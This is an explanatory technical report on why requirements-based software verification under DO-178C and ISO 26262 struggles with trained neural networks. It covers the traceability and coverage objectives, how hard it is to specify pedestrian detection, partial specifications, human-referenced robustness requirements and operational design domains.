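# Why requirements-based verification breaks down for neural networks

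## How requirements-based verification works

Requirements-based verification is the established way of showing that safety-critical software is correct. Engineers write down what the software must do, derive tests, reviews and analyses from those requirements, and check that the code implements every requirement and that all of the code traces back to a requirement. Two standards govern most of this work: DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*) for aircraft software, and ISO 26262 for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, including their software. Both were developed for programs whose behaviour people decide on and write down. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data instead, so several steps of the method stop working for it.

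### The two standards

RTCA, an American standards organisation, issued the first DO-178 in 1982 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning implicit in the guidance, describes the 2011 version as only an update, because the committee was instructed to keep it compatible with DO-178B. The core of the method is therefore more than thirty years old.

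The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts DO-178C as one means of showing compliance and will consider others. A developer who chooses it should satisfy every objective that applies to the software, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). An objective is a result the developer has to demonstrate, for example that tests cover every high-level requirement. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) counts about 71 objectives. How many apply depends on the software's design assurance level (DAL), which depends on what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed or malfunctioned. The severity classes and permitted probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the level letters come from DO-178C.

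| Failure condition | Effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
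| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the figure of 10⁻⁹ from the number of hours a fleet flies. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

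ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, uses a scale that runs in the opposite order, from A, the least strict, to D, the most strict. Engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, how often vehicles are in the situation where it could happen, and how well the driver or others could still control it. Together, these ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A fault in electric power steering is typically rated D, and a failed rear light is typically rated A. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware faults but not for software errors. For software, it lists design and testing methods and recommends them more strongly at higher ASILs.

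### Why the standards judge the process

A table of permitted failure rates suggests an obvious procedure: run the software for long enough and count the failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long that would take. If a system may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, and failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

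μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

With *n* copies on test, the expected wait for *r* failures is μ × *r*/*n*. The expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too little data for a sound estimate. Statistical models that extrapolate from the bugs found so far don't make testing practical either. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to experimental data and found that it would take about 340,000 years of testing to find the last bug that kept the program from reaching its target.

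These numbers depend heavily on how often the software acts. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second. By the same calculation, a system that took one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if a rig could test each input in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also says that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and warns that engineers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. But Ashmore doesn't expect the measurement to be practical in every case, so he doesn't expect standards to make it an explicit objective.

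Engineers may also be unable to test a complex or highly integrated system exhaustively because, as the FAA notes, they may be unable to determine all the states it can be in. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance in place of exhaustive testing. Development assurance is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, done with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. In answering comments on a 2016 rule proposal, EASA, the European aviation regulator, said that for development errors it takes "extremely improbable" to mean a level of confidence in the process, such as development assurance level (DAL) A.

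This leaves what Rushby calls a conundrum. The targets are failure rates and the objectives are all about correctness, so why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures? Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, runs through the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it operates. Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure probability, so

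P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect).

Nuclear regulators conservatively set the first factor to 1 and use random testing to bound the second. Aviation regulators instead set the second factor to 1 and rely entirely on the development process. How much that process achieves is uncertain. From the incidents on record, Rushby roughly guessed that Level A development gives a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴, far above 10⁻⁹, and that much of the remaining assurance comes from massive testing of complete aircraft, for which developers claim no credit.

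### One small function, from requirement to test

Suppose an aircraft needs a warning that sounds when it is low and either its landing gear or its flaps are up. Real ground-proximity warning systems contain something similar; the figures and labels here are invented. At the top stands a requirement on the aircraft's systems as a whole:

- SR-1: The system shall warn the crew when the aircraft is close to the ground and not configured for landing.

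The software team refines it into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do:

- HLR-1: The software shall switch the warning on when the height is below 500 feet and the gear is up or the flaps are up.
- HLR-2: The software shall keep the warning off in all other cases.

Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from them directly:

- LLR-1: Set `low` to true if `height_ft` is less than 500, and otherwise to false.
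- LLR-2: Return true if `low` is true and at least one of `gear_up` and `flaps_up` is true. Otherwise return false.
- LLR-3 (derived): Evaluate the warning ten times a second.

LLR-3 is a derived requirement. It comes from a design choice and traces to nothing above it, since neither SR-1 nor the high-level requirements mention a rate. The software team therefore has to pass it to the safety engineers, who check that a delay of up to a tenth of a second does no harm. The code itself is short:

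```c
bool config_warning(int height_ft, bool gear_up, bool flaps_up)
{
    bool low = height_ft < 500;            /* LLR-1 */
    return low && (gear_up || flaps_up);   /* LLR-2 */
}
```

The scheduler, which is separate code that calls this function, implements LLR-3. Testers then write test cases from the high-level requirements. They take the expected result from the requirement, not from a run of the program. The basis for judging whether an output is correct is called the test oracle.

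| Test | Height (ft) | Gear | Flaps | Expected warning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 499 | up | down | on | HLR-1 |
| T2 | 499 | down | up | on | HLR-1 |
| T3 | 499 | down | down | off | HLR-2 |
| T4 | 500 | up | down | off | HLR-2 |

The labels are the trace links, and a reviewer can follow them in both directions. The reviewer can start at SR-1 and confirm that each requirement leads to more detailed ones, to code and to tests, or pick any line of code and check which requirement it serves. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a verification-tool vendor's handbook, calls this traceability the foundation of DO-178C development.

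Now suppose the programmer had also added `if (height_ft == 0) return false;` to silence the horn on the ground. All four tests would still pass, but a tool that records which statements the tests executed would show that this `return false` never ran. Such a tool measures structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the requirements-based tests exercised. The team would then have to explain the line. It addresses a real problem, since under HLR-1 the warning sounds in every parked aircraft whose flaps are up. The team would either add the missing requirement and a test for it, or remove the line.

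### The inference behind the chain

Put together, the steps amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The requirements are complete and correct.
2. Every piece of code traces to a requirement.
3. Tests cover every requirement, and the software passes them.
4. Structural coverage shows that no code is left unexplained.

If all four hold, the software does what was asked and nothing else. Shankar and colleagues describe a newer scheme, the Overarching Properties, with much the same goal: the developers have accurately captured the system's intent, the system is correct with respect to that intent, and anything it does beyond that is innocuous.

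Requirements-based verification depends most on the requirements being complete, but its other steps do the least to check this. The example above has a second fault. After take-off the crew retracts the gear while the aircraft is still below 500 feet, so the warning would sound on every departure. Every test still passes and every line has a trace link. Coverage analysis also misses the fault, because it compares the code with the requirements, and take-off is missing from both. Based on incident reports and anecdotal evidence, Rushby concludes that essentially all flight-software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Rushby also wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted as designed on a false reading from a single sensor.

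Tracing code to requirements works only if a person can read the code and see what it is for. Testing works only if one input can represent many others. If the height is a 16-bit whole number, the function has 262,144 possible inputs, and only four are tested. A pass at 499 feet is evidence about 300 feet because both heights take the same path through code that somebody has read and understood.

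DO-178C does not set out this argument, so Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct it. At Level D, they arrived at two main premises: the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. The objectives on planning, configuration management and quality assurance form a separate part of the argument, which gives confidence in the evidence. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no stated reason why a given set of objectives should suffice for its conclusion, and could only record that the guidance treats it as sufficient. They also found that the whole argument depends on a separate safety assessment to supply valid system requirements. The case for the method therefore rests largely on its record, which is good but comes from software of the kind shown above.

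### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it. Its basic unit takes some inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds the products together with one more adjustable number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The unit then applies a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), so positive values pass through and negative values become zero. With weights of 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 0.3, inputs of 2 and 1 give z = −0.7, so the output is 0. If the second input drops to 0.2, z rises to 0.9, and the output is also 0.9.

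A layer is a set of such units side by side, and a deep network is a stack of layers in which each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The ReLU keeps the stack from being equivalent to a single weighted sum and lets the network approximate very complicated relations, such as the one between the pixels of a camera image and the position of a runway.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. In supervised training, engineers collect examples and label each with the right answer. A training program starts from random weights, runs the examples through the network, and computes a loss *L*, a number that grows with the gap between the outputs and the labels. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss,

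w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards the engineers measure performance on labelled examples that they kept out of the training.

During inference, when the trained network runs on new inputs, its weights no longer change. The inference program is a simple loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. Programmers can write requirements for that loop, trace it and test it like any other code. But the same loop would run a runway detector or a speech recogniser, depending on which file of weights it loads. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) identifies this as the difficulty, because the control flow is very simple and the functional behaviour is contained in the arrays of weights.

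This report does not cover networks that keep adjusting their weights in operation. They raise a further problem, because evidence gathered before delivery would describe a function that no longer exists. Regulators make the same distinction. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI and will begin with learned AI. EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline with supervised learning, and none in items at Level A or B.

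### The question to put to each objective

Even when a network's weights are frozen, a developer has to assess each objective separately, with four possible results. The objective cannot be met, it can be met but doing so gives no evidence about the network, it may be possible to meet if its terms are reinterpreted, or it applies unchanged.

Dmitriev and colleagues examined how the DO-178C objectives apply to a neural network at Level D. They judge it practically impossible to trace individual weights to the functions they serve, so the traceability objectives cannot be met where they apply to the network itself. Structural coverage is easy to achieve but almost uninformative, because a single randomly chosen input can execute all the code. The objective to develop high-level requirements can be met if it is reinterpreted. If training happens at system level and the software team receives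 the finished network as a design model, the requirements behind the training take the place of high-level requirements. Loading the executable code into the target computer is unchanged. Under this interpretation, they find every Level D objective achievable, largely because their workflow treats the network as low-level requirements, and the objectives for those begin at Level C.

Most of the dispute is over the changed readings, because reinterpreting an objective requires deciding what it was for. DO-178B already allowed alternative methods that satisfy the intent of an objective, but Rushby points out that the guidance seldom states the intent. His example is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest coverage measure, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. Its purpose might be to make testing thorough,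 to force the requirements to be as detailed as the code's branches, or to expose code that no requirement explains. A substitute that made testing of a neural network more thorough would serve the first purpose but could miss the other two.

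## Why a learned function has no complete specification

ISO 26262, like DO-178C, calls for specifications detailed enough to implement. Three short lines were enough for the landing-configuration warning, but engineers can write only part of such a specification for a car that has to detect every pedestrian.

### Refining "detect every pedestrian"

Suppose the high-level requirement is that the software shall report every pedestrian in the camera image. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that engineers can state such a requirement completely and trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. The difficulty arises one level down, where a programmer needs to know what counts as a pedestrian.

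Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try to define a pedestrian by shape and posture: an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, and is standing. Nearly everything that fits this definition is a pedestrian, but the definition excludes many pedestrians. Their counterexamples are a person sitting in a wheelchair, a person missing an arm, and a person whose head is behind another object. A long coat that hides the legs causes the same problem. If the programmer loosens the definition to accept anything with a head and one visible limb, it also accepts statues, posters and shop-window mannequins. An extra rule that excludes figures behind shop windows will fail for a real person standing behind the glass of a bus shelter.

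A patient team could go on adding rules like these, but it would still be stuck on the words in them. In logical form, the shape rule reads roughly:

An object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, and these parts are connected.

A programmer can code the "if" and the "and" in the pedestrian rule, but not Leg. In an image, a leg is a patch of pixels whose values depend on the trousers, the light, the distance and the angle, and it is as hard to define as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. LLR-1 in the warning example avoids it because an instrument supplies `height_ft` as a number, but the pedestrian rule never reduces to terms like that.

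Engineers do write more detailed rules than this, but they write them for annotators, the people who draw boxes around objects in the training images and name them. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) works through an example for automatic emergency braking. In its rules, a pedestrian is any live person on foot, including someone pushing a bicycle. A rider is any person on a bicycle, e-scooter or skateboard. A wheelchair user is a rider with an extra label, because wheelchairs move more slowly. Annotators ignore reflections in shop fronts. If a pedestrian is partly hidden, annotators draw the box around the full estimated body, down to where the feet should be.

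Part of the definition of a pedestrian is convention, which a project can settle by writing down its choice. For example, Salay and Czarnecki count a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, while Peng and colleagues count the same person as a rider. Even so, the definitions have gaps, since somebody lying in the road is neither on foot nor on a vehicle. None of the rules explains how to find a person in an array of pixels. Annotators can follow the instruction "Draw the box around the full estimated body" only because they already know what a body looks like, so the refined requirement still depends on a person who can already do the task.

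### The break in the chain

In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the certification company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch described this break in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. ISO 26262 is based on the V-model, in which each level of specification refines the one above and has its own tests. For object recognition, they argue, only sample data connect the safety goal to the software. Engineers choose a general-purpose function and train it on the samples. The higher-level requirements are about braking for obstacles, while the lower-level ones describe a learning program that could be recognising anything. Module tests can then show that "neurons behave like neurons" but give no evidence that the system meets the safety goal.

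Ordinary specifications can have such problems too. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a court case about an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as acceleration above a certain threshold. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened and caused a crash, even though the software had met its specification. But engineers can study a rule about acceleration before they build anything, and estimate how often it will be wrong. With a learned function, the rule that generalises from the samples doesn't exist until training has finished, so nobody can assess it in advance.

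### Tasks that resist specification and tasks that do not

Salay and colleagues suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". A car has to perceive human categories, and they cite psychological evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that people also rely on examples. If so, the difficulty comes from the task. Programmers writing a pedestrian detector by hand would lack the same low-level requirements, even though they could read every line of their code.

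Other networks do work that somebody has already specified. For example, if a network is trained to reproduce a large lookup table, the table is its specification. Developers may still prefer the network because it is smaller or faster.

The two situations damage verification in different ways. Salay and Czarnecki quantified the difference by weighting each verification and testing method in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends it, then calculating the share that stays usable in each situation.

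| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification exists, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

"Verification" here means reviews and analyses such as inspections and walk-throughs. The figures count methods, not the faults each method finds, and they depend on the two researchers' judgement of which methods apply. The pattern still makes sense, because testers who have a specification know the right answer for any input they choose, even if they can't read the code. For a pedestrian network, they have neither a complete specification nor readable code.

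When a task can be specified, the simple remedy is to avoid learning. Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate that requires developers to program a component if a programmed version can acceptably implement the safety requirement. Their example is "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which they think engineers could specify precisely and implement with lidar, radar and signal processing. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, that requirement may be enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things. It isn't enough if the car can avoid only one of two obstacles and needs to know which is a person. In ordinary driving, the car might also brake hard for a windblown plastic sheet, since that is an obstacle too, and endanger the car behind.

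### Is the data set the specification?

One common answer to this gap is that the specification exists as data. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives a version of this view, describing the model's behaviour as that of "a learned specification derived from data". According to the same passage, the system may behave incorrectly even when the code is correct. This makes sense only if there is a standard of correct behaviour besides the model.

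A finite set of examples fixes the output at those examples and nowhere else. Suppose the data consist of two points, *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(1) = 1. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* fits them. So does

f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)

for every value of *c*, because the added term is zero at both points. Halfway between them, at *x* = 0.5, the output is 0.5 − 0.25*c*, which can be any number at all. More examples add more fixed points without removing the freedom in between. What settles the output there is the kind of function the engineers chose and the way they trained it. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the risk with samples from a sine curve and a straight line tuned to fit them. The line is accurate on the samples and wrong elsewhere, and no further tuning can bend it.

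In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) take the view that the notion of specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. A specification consisting of the data, training program and random starting values could determine every weight, but it would be useless for finding faults because whatever network came out would be correct by definition. Salay and colleagues similarly say that training is not a verification process, because the trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow.

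A data set also falls short of the criteria that standards set for requirements. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) writes that DO-178C requires them to be accurate, unambiguous, consistent, verifiable, traceable, suitably detailed and free of unintended functionality. Zietsman adds that completeness is a property of the whole set of requirements, not of individual ones.

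A single label is unambiguous in form, since it is a box with exact coordinates and a name, but it leaves open which properties of the object justify the name. If everyone in the pictures is upright, the labels fit "person" and "upright object of about that size" equally well, and a reviewer who checks each picture will find every label correct.

Consistency is harder to check in labelled images than in written sentences. Peng and colleagues report that one annotator may box only the visible torso of a partly hidden pedestrian while another estimates the whole body. Each label looks reasonable alone, so the contradiction is visible only when someone compares the two images. In their worked example, the quality team audits 10% of the delivered frames each week. Under the contract, a batch is accepted if annotators found more than 99% of the road users and more than 95% of the labels separating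 pedestrians from riders are right. These targets are demanding for annotation, but they still allow the "specification" to omit almost one road user in a hundred, and no reviewer would approve a written requirement known to be wrong that often.

Omissions are worse because a missing example gives the reviewer nothing to question. Someone reviewing the warning function could read its two sentences and ask about take-off, but someone reviewing 100,000 street scenes won't notice that none shows a person on crutches unless they think to search for one. Peng and colleagues set quotas in advance, for instance at least 10% wheelchair users and 5% children, but this helps only with groups that somebody thought of. They map their scheme against 18 known types of annotation error and find that it addresses at least one root cause of each, though this is their own analysis rather than the result of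 a trial. They also accept that no template prevents fatigue or subconscious bias.

As for verifiability, testers can check whether a network reproduces the labels, but Spanfelner and colleagues object that passing this check shows compliance with the samples and not with the safety goal. A data set is better understood as evidence about what people want than as a specification, and it is also a work product that needs requirements of its own.

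### Partial specifications and formal properties

Engineers who cannot write a complete specification can still write down what they know for certain. Salay and Czarnecki propose changing ISO 26262 to require the strongest partial specification of a learned component's behaviour that anyone can write, along with a specification of its data. A partial specification is a formal constraint that every input and output must satisfy, so it also covers inputs that are not in the data set.

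It can take several forms. A sufficient condition identifies things that are definitely pedestrians, as the rule about arms and legs does. A necessary condition rules things out: a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. (The 2017 paper had put the limit at nine feet, so even this rule involves some judgement.) An invariant names a change to the input that must leave the output alone. If *F* is the network and *g* shifts the image one pixel to the right, then

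F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

Engineers may know that a network's numerical output can only move in one direction as a given input increases, a property called monotonicity. For example, an estimate of stopping distance must never fall as speed rises if all else stays equal.

Such constraints are useful during operation as well as in testing. A monitor can reject a "pedestrian" twelve feet tall. If the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car can fall back on the height rule and treat anything under eight feet tall as a person. That would be far too cautious as a general policy but is tolerable in doubtful cases.

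The constraints that are easy to check do little to replace the missing requirement, because a network can satisfy them without detecting anyone. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies the height rule because it never reports anyone too tall, and it satisfies every invariant because its answer never changes. Only the sufficient condition would expose it, and checking that condition automatically requires a program that can find arms and legs.

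Invariants also need limits that are hard to state. Taken literally, the shift rule is false, because applying it 2,000 times to an image 1,920 pixels wide moves the pedestrian out of the picture, yet the required answer is still "yes". Similarly, a little added snow should make no difference, but enough of it hides everything, and an engineer cannot derive the limit from the concept of a pedestrian.

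### Using human performance as the limit

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, find that line by experiment. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's decision either. They measure the size of a change with an existing score of image quality, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which was designed to match human judgements. For an original image *x* and a degraded version *x′*,

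Δᵥ = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

and Δᵥ is zero if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. A value near 1 means that the change has destroyed most of the visible information.

About 2,000 online participants each saw an image for 200 milliseconds and answered "car" or "not car". The researchers used eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and compression, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. They collected five answers per image, and no participant saw two versions of the same picture. They then sorted the pairs by Δᵥ and looked for the point where human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals. For photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that point was a Δᵥ of 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and 0.48 for random colour changes.

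This gives a requirement that a program can check. For frost, the network must be at least as accurate on images with Δᵥ of up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second requirement is that its answers stay the same, whether right or wrong, up to a limit that the researchers measured separately. Testing this second requirement doesn't take labelled images, and it catches different faults. For example, one model ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for consistency.

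None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The six ImageNet models lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy, while one of the seven trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, lost eight points when the contrast changed. The test is stricter for networks than for people. The human limit is the point where a drop in performance becomes statistically detectable, but a network passes only if the test shows with 95% confidence that its performance has not dropped. A network that was exactly as good on the altered images would therefore usually fail.

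The method has two larger limits as a substitute for a specification. First, its thresholds apply to one task and one kind of image. The threshold for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a carmaker would need new experiments for its own cameras and roads. Second, the requirements are relative. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a network recognises a third of the cars both before and after a change in brightness, and so meets the accuracy requirement. A network that always answers "no" would meet both requirements. Human-referenced requirements put a sensible range on an invariant, but somebody still has to specify how well the network must perform.

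### Refining requirements through failures

More recent work gives up on completing the specification in advance. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, start from a standard formula in requirements engineering,

D, S ⊨ R,

which means that if the assumptions *D* about the environment hold and the machine meets its specification *S*, then the requirement *R* is satisfied. For a learned component, *S* includes the training data and the trained model, and much of *D* is unstated. Their method searches a simulator for situations in which *R* fails. Engineers then decide whether each situation is one the car ought to handle, and change the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement itself.

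One team tested the requirement "always detect pedestrian" on an off-the-shelf detector controlling a simulated car's brakes. The detector consistently missed children, even in conditions where it detected adults fairly reliably. It also had trouble at short distances, with some clothing, and in fog. A larger model was more accurate but 28% slower, and at short range the delay made the car brake too late. Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of children cut the collision rate in the previously failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather, while 50 examples made almost no difference. In a separate repair, the team did not change the network but made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, which reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs.

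These experiments are small, with as few as five runs per type of pedestrian in fog, and the images of children came from a data set built with the same simulator. Still, they show that the requirement gains limits on visibility, thresholds for confidence and delay, and a list of conditions that once caused failures, but never a definition of a pedestrian. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or that the process converges, since a repair can cause new failures elsewhere.

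The approach also depends on somebody recording each change. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers in automotive perception for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* and concluded that the records often lag behind. Teams retrain models and upgrade sensors, and the documented requirements stop matching what the system does. New abilities, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, bring expectations about timing and confidence that nobody writes down. The remarks they quote are mostly general comments about fast-changing technology, and the study does not measure the size of the mismatch.

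## The operational design domain as the boundary of the input space

The operational design domain (ODD) is an attempt to write down the assumptions about the environment, the *D* in the formula *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*. It specifies the conditions under which a system or component should work, and whatever engineers prove or measure about the network applies only under those conditions.

A proof tool cannot start without such a boundary. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) states the task as follows: for a network *N*, a set of inputs φ and a set of acceptable outputs ψ, show that

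N(x) ∈ ψ for every x ∈ φ,

or produce a counterexample, meaning an input in φ whose output is not in ψ. Suppose φ is simply everything the network accepts. For grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, that is about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images, nearly all of them noise. The tool would soon find some noise that the network confidently classifies as a seven, but this says nothing about how it reads real digits.

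Accuracy figures depend on the domain too. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, "an essential prerequisite" for performance guarantees is that inputs in operation fit the distribution identified during development (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024). The landing warning needed no separate document for this, because a reader could see what its code did with every input.

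### From the aircraft to the network

The concept comes from the car industry. There, it meant the conditions in which an automated driving system should operate safely, such as the weather, area and time of day (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). Aircraft engineers already did something similar by writing flight envelopes, which give the permitted combinations of altitude and speed. EASA considers that practice not formal enough for systems with learned components (2024, *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*).

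The term "ODD" can apply to a whole system or only to its learned component. For a car, it usually describes the whole driving system. EASA calls the domain of the whole system the operational domain (OD) and keeps "ODD" for the learned component, which consists of the network and the items that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The component's ODD refines the OD and can add parameters that are not meaningful to a pilot, such as the contrast of a camera image or blur caused by vibration. Its ranges are often narrower than the OD's, because the network may perform well enough in only part of the OD. Under EASA's definition, the ODD must also include the distribution of each parameter and any dependence between parameters.

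*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the network's domain from the component's. Its example is a component that works during take-off and has two parameters, altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the speed of sound).

| Domain | Mach number | Altitude | Reason for the limits |
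|---|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | Take-off part of the flight envelope |
| Network | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft | Too little training data from below sea level |
| Component, as flown | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | Heavy cargo aircraft take off faster |

A take-off from an airport 500 feet below sea level is therefore a valid input for the component but not for the network, so another part of the component has to intercept and handle it.

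The last row of the table shows a mistake in the domain, since nobody had thought of cargo aircraft. A range check in operation would reveal that mistake. A missing parameter is worse because a range check may not reveal it. For example, the speed of sound rises with temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. If the training data came from cooler days, the network can receive two values well inside their ranges and give an answer suited to different conditions. Kaakai and colleagues call such an input a novelty. They warn that monitoring may not detect it, because engineers who knew how to detect it would already have made the relevant feature a parameter.

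### From conditions to sets of inputs

Engineers have to turn a description in words into a set of inputs. Dario and colleagues do this for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

1. *Operating conditions.* The runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible, the aircraft is on a normal approach to it, and it is clear daylight with no fog or rain.
2. *Measurable parameters.* "On a normal approach" becomes the aircraft's distance from the runway, its vertical and sideways angles to it, and its roll, pitch and yaw.
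3. *Ranges and distributions.* The distance lies between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, the vertical angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the roll within 10 degrees either way. EASA's definition would also require engineers to state how often each value occurs.
4. *Inputs.* The domain is now the set of all images that a camera could take under these conditions.

Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic training images from an existing runway collection against the ranges, and only 7,868 (64%) were inside them. They could do this because each image came with a record of the aircraft's position and attitude. They could not check the weather or the light, which the records didn't include.

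This check established the aircraft's position without using any pixels, so it left open what the image contained. For some conditions, engineers cannot complete the fourth step. Meteorologists define light rain as up to about 2.5 millimetres an hour, and engineers can use a rain gauge to tell whether a given minute qualifies. But the rainfall rate does not determine the value of any pixel. The same rain may cover one lens with droplets and leave another clear. If the drops do not show, the camera may record the same array of pixels as it would have on a dry day, so that array is both inside and outside the set of "images in light rain". To judge rain from pixels, engineers would have to train a second network, and "rain" would be as hard to specify for it as "pedestrian" was for the first.

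EASA accepts that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need a "semantic approach", and asks experts to review them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define the two domains, and proposes a standard table format. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* reports the same problem for cars, where existing definitions are often too ambiguous to confirm that a data set contains the conditions they name.

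A program can calculate brightness, contrast and blur directly from the pixels, but a photograph of a kitchen can have the right values for all three. Proof researchers have therefore used substitutes for the full set. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) asks what a "reasonable" handwritten digit would be, finds no usable definition, and proves properties over small boxes around test images instead:

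{x : every pixel of x differs from the test image by at most δ}.

These boxes cover very little of the domain. Shifting a sharp runway image one pixel sideways greatly changes the pixels along every edge, so the shifted image usually falls outside the box.

Another approach is to use a second network to define which images are plausible. *VeriFlow* (2024) does this for handwritten digits. Its counterexamples are odd but recognisable digits that the classifier labels with too much confidence, which is a fault worth fixing. However, the guarantee depends on how well the second network captures what is plausible, a weakness that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges for a similar method.

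### Product of ranges or convex hull

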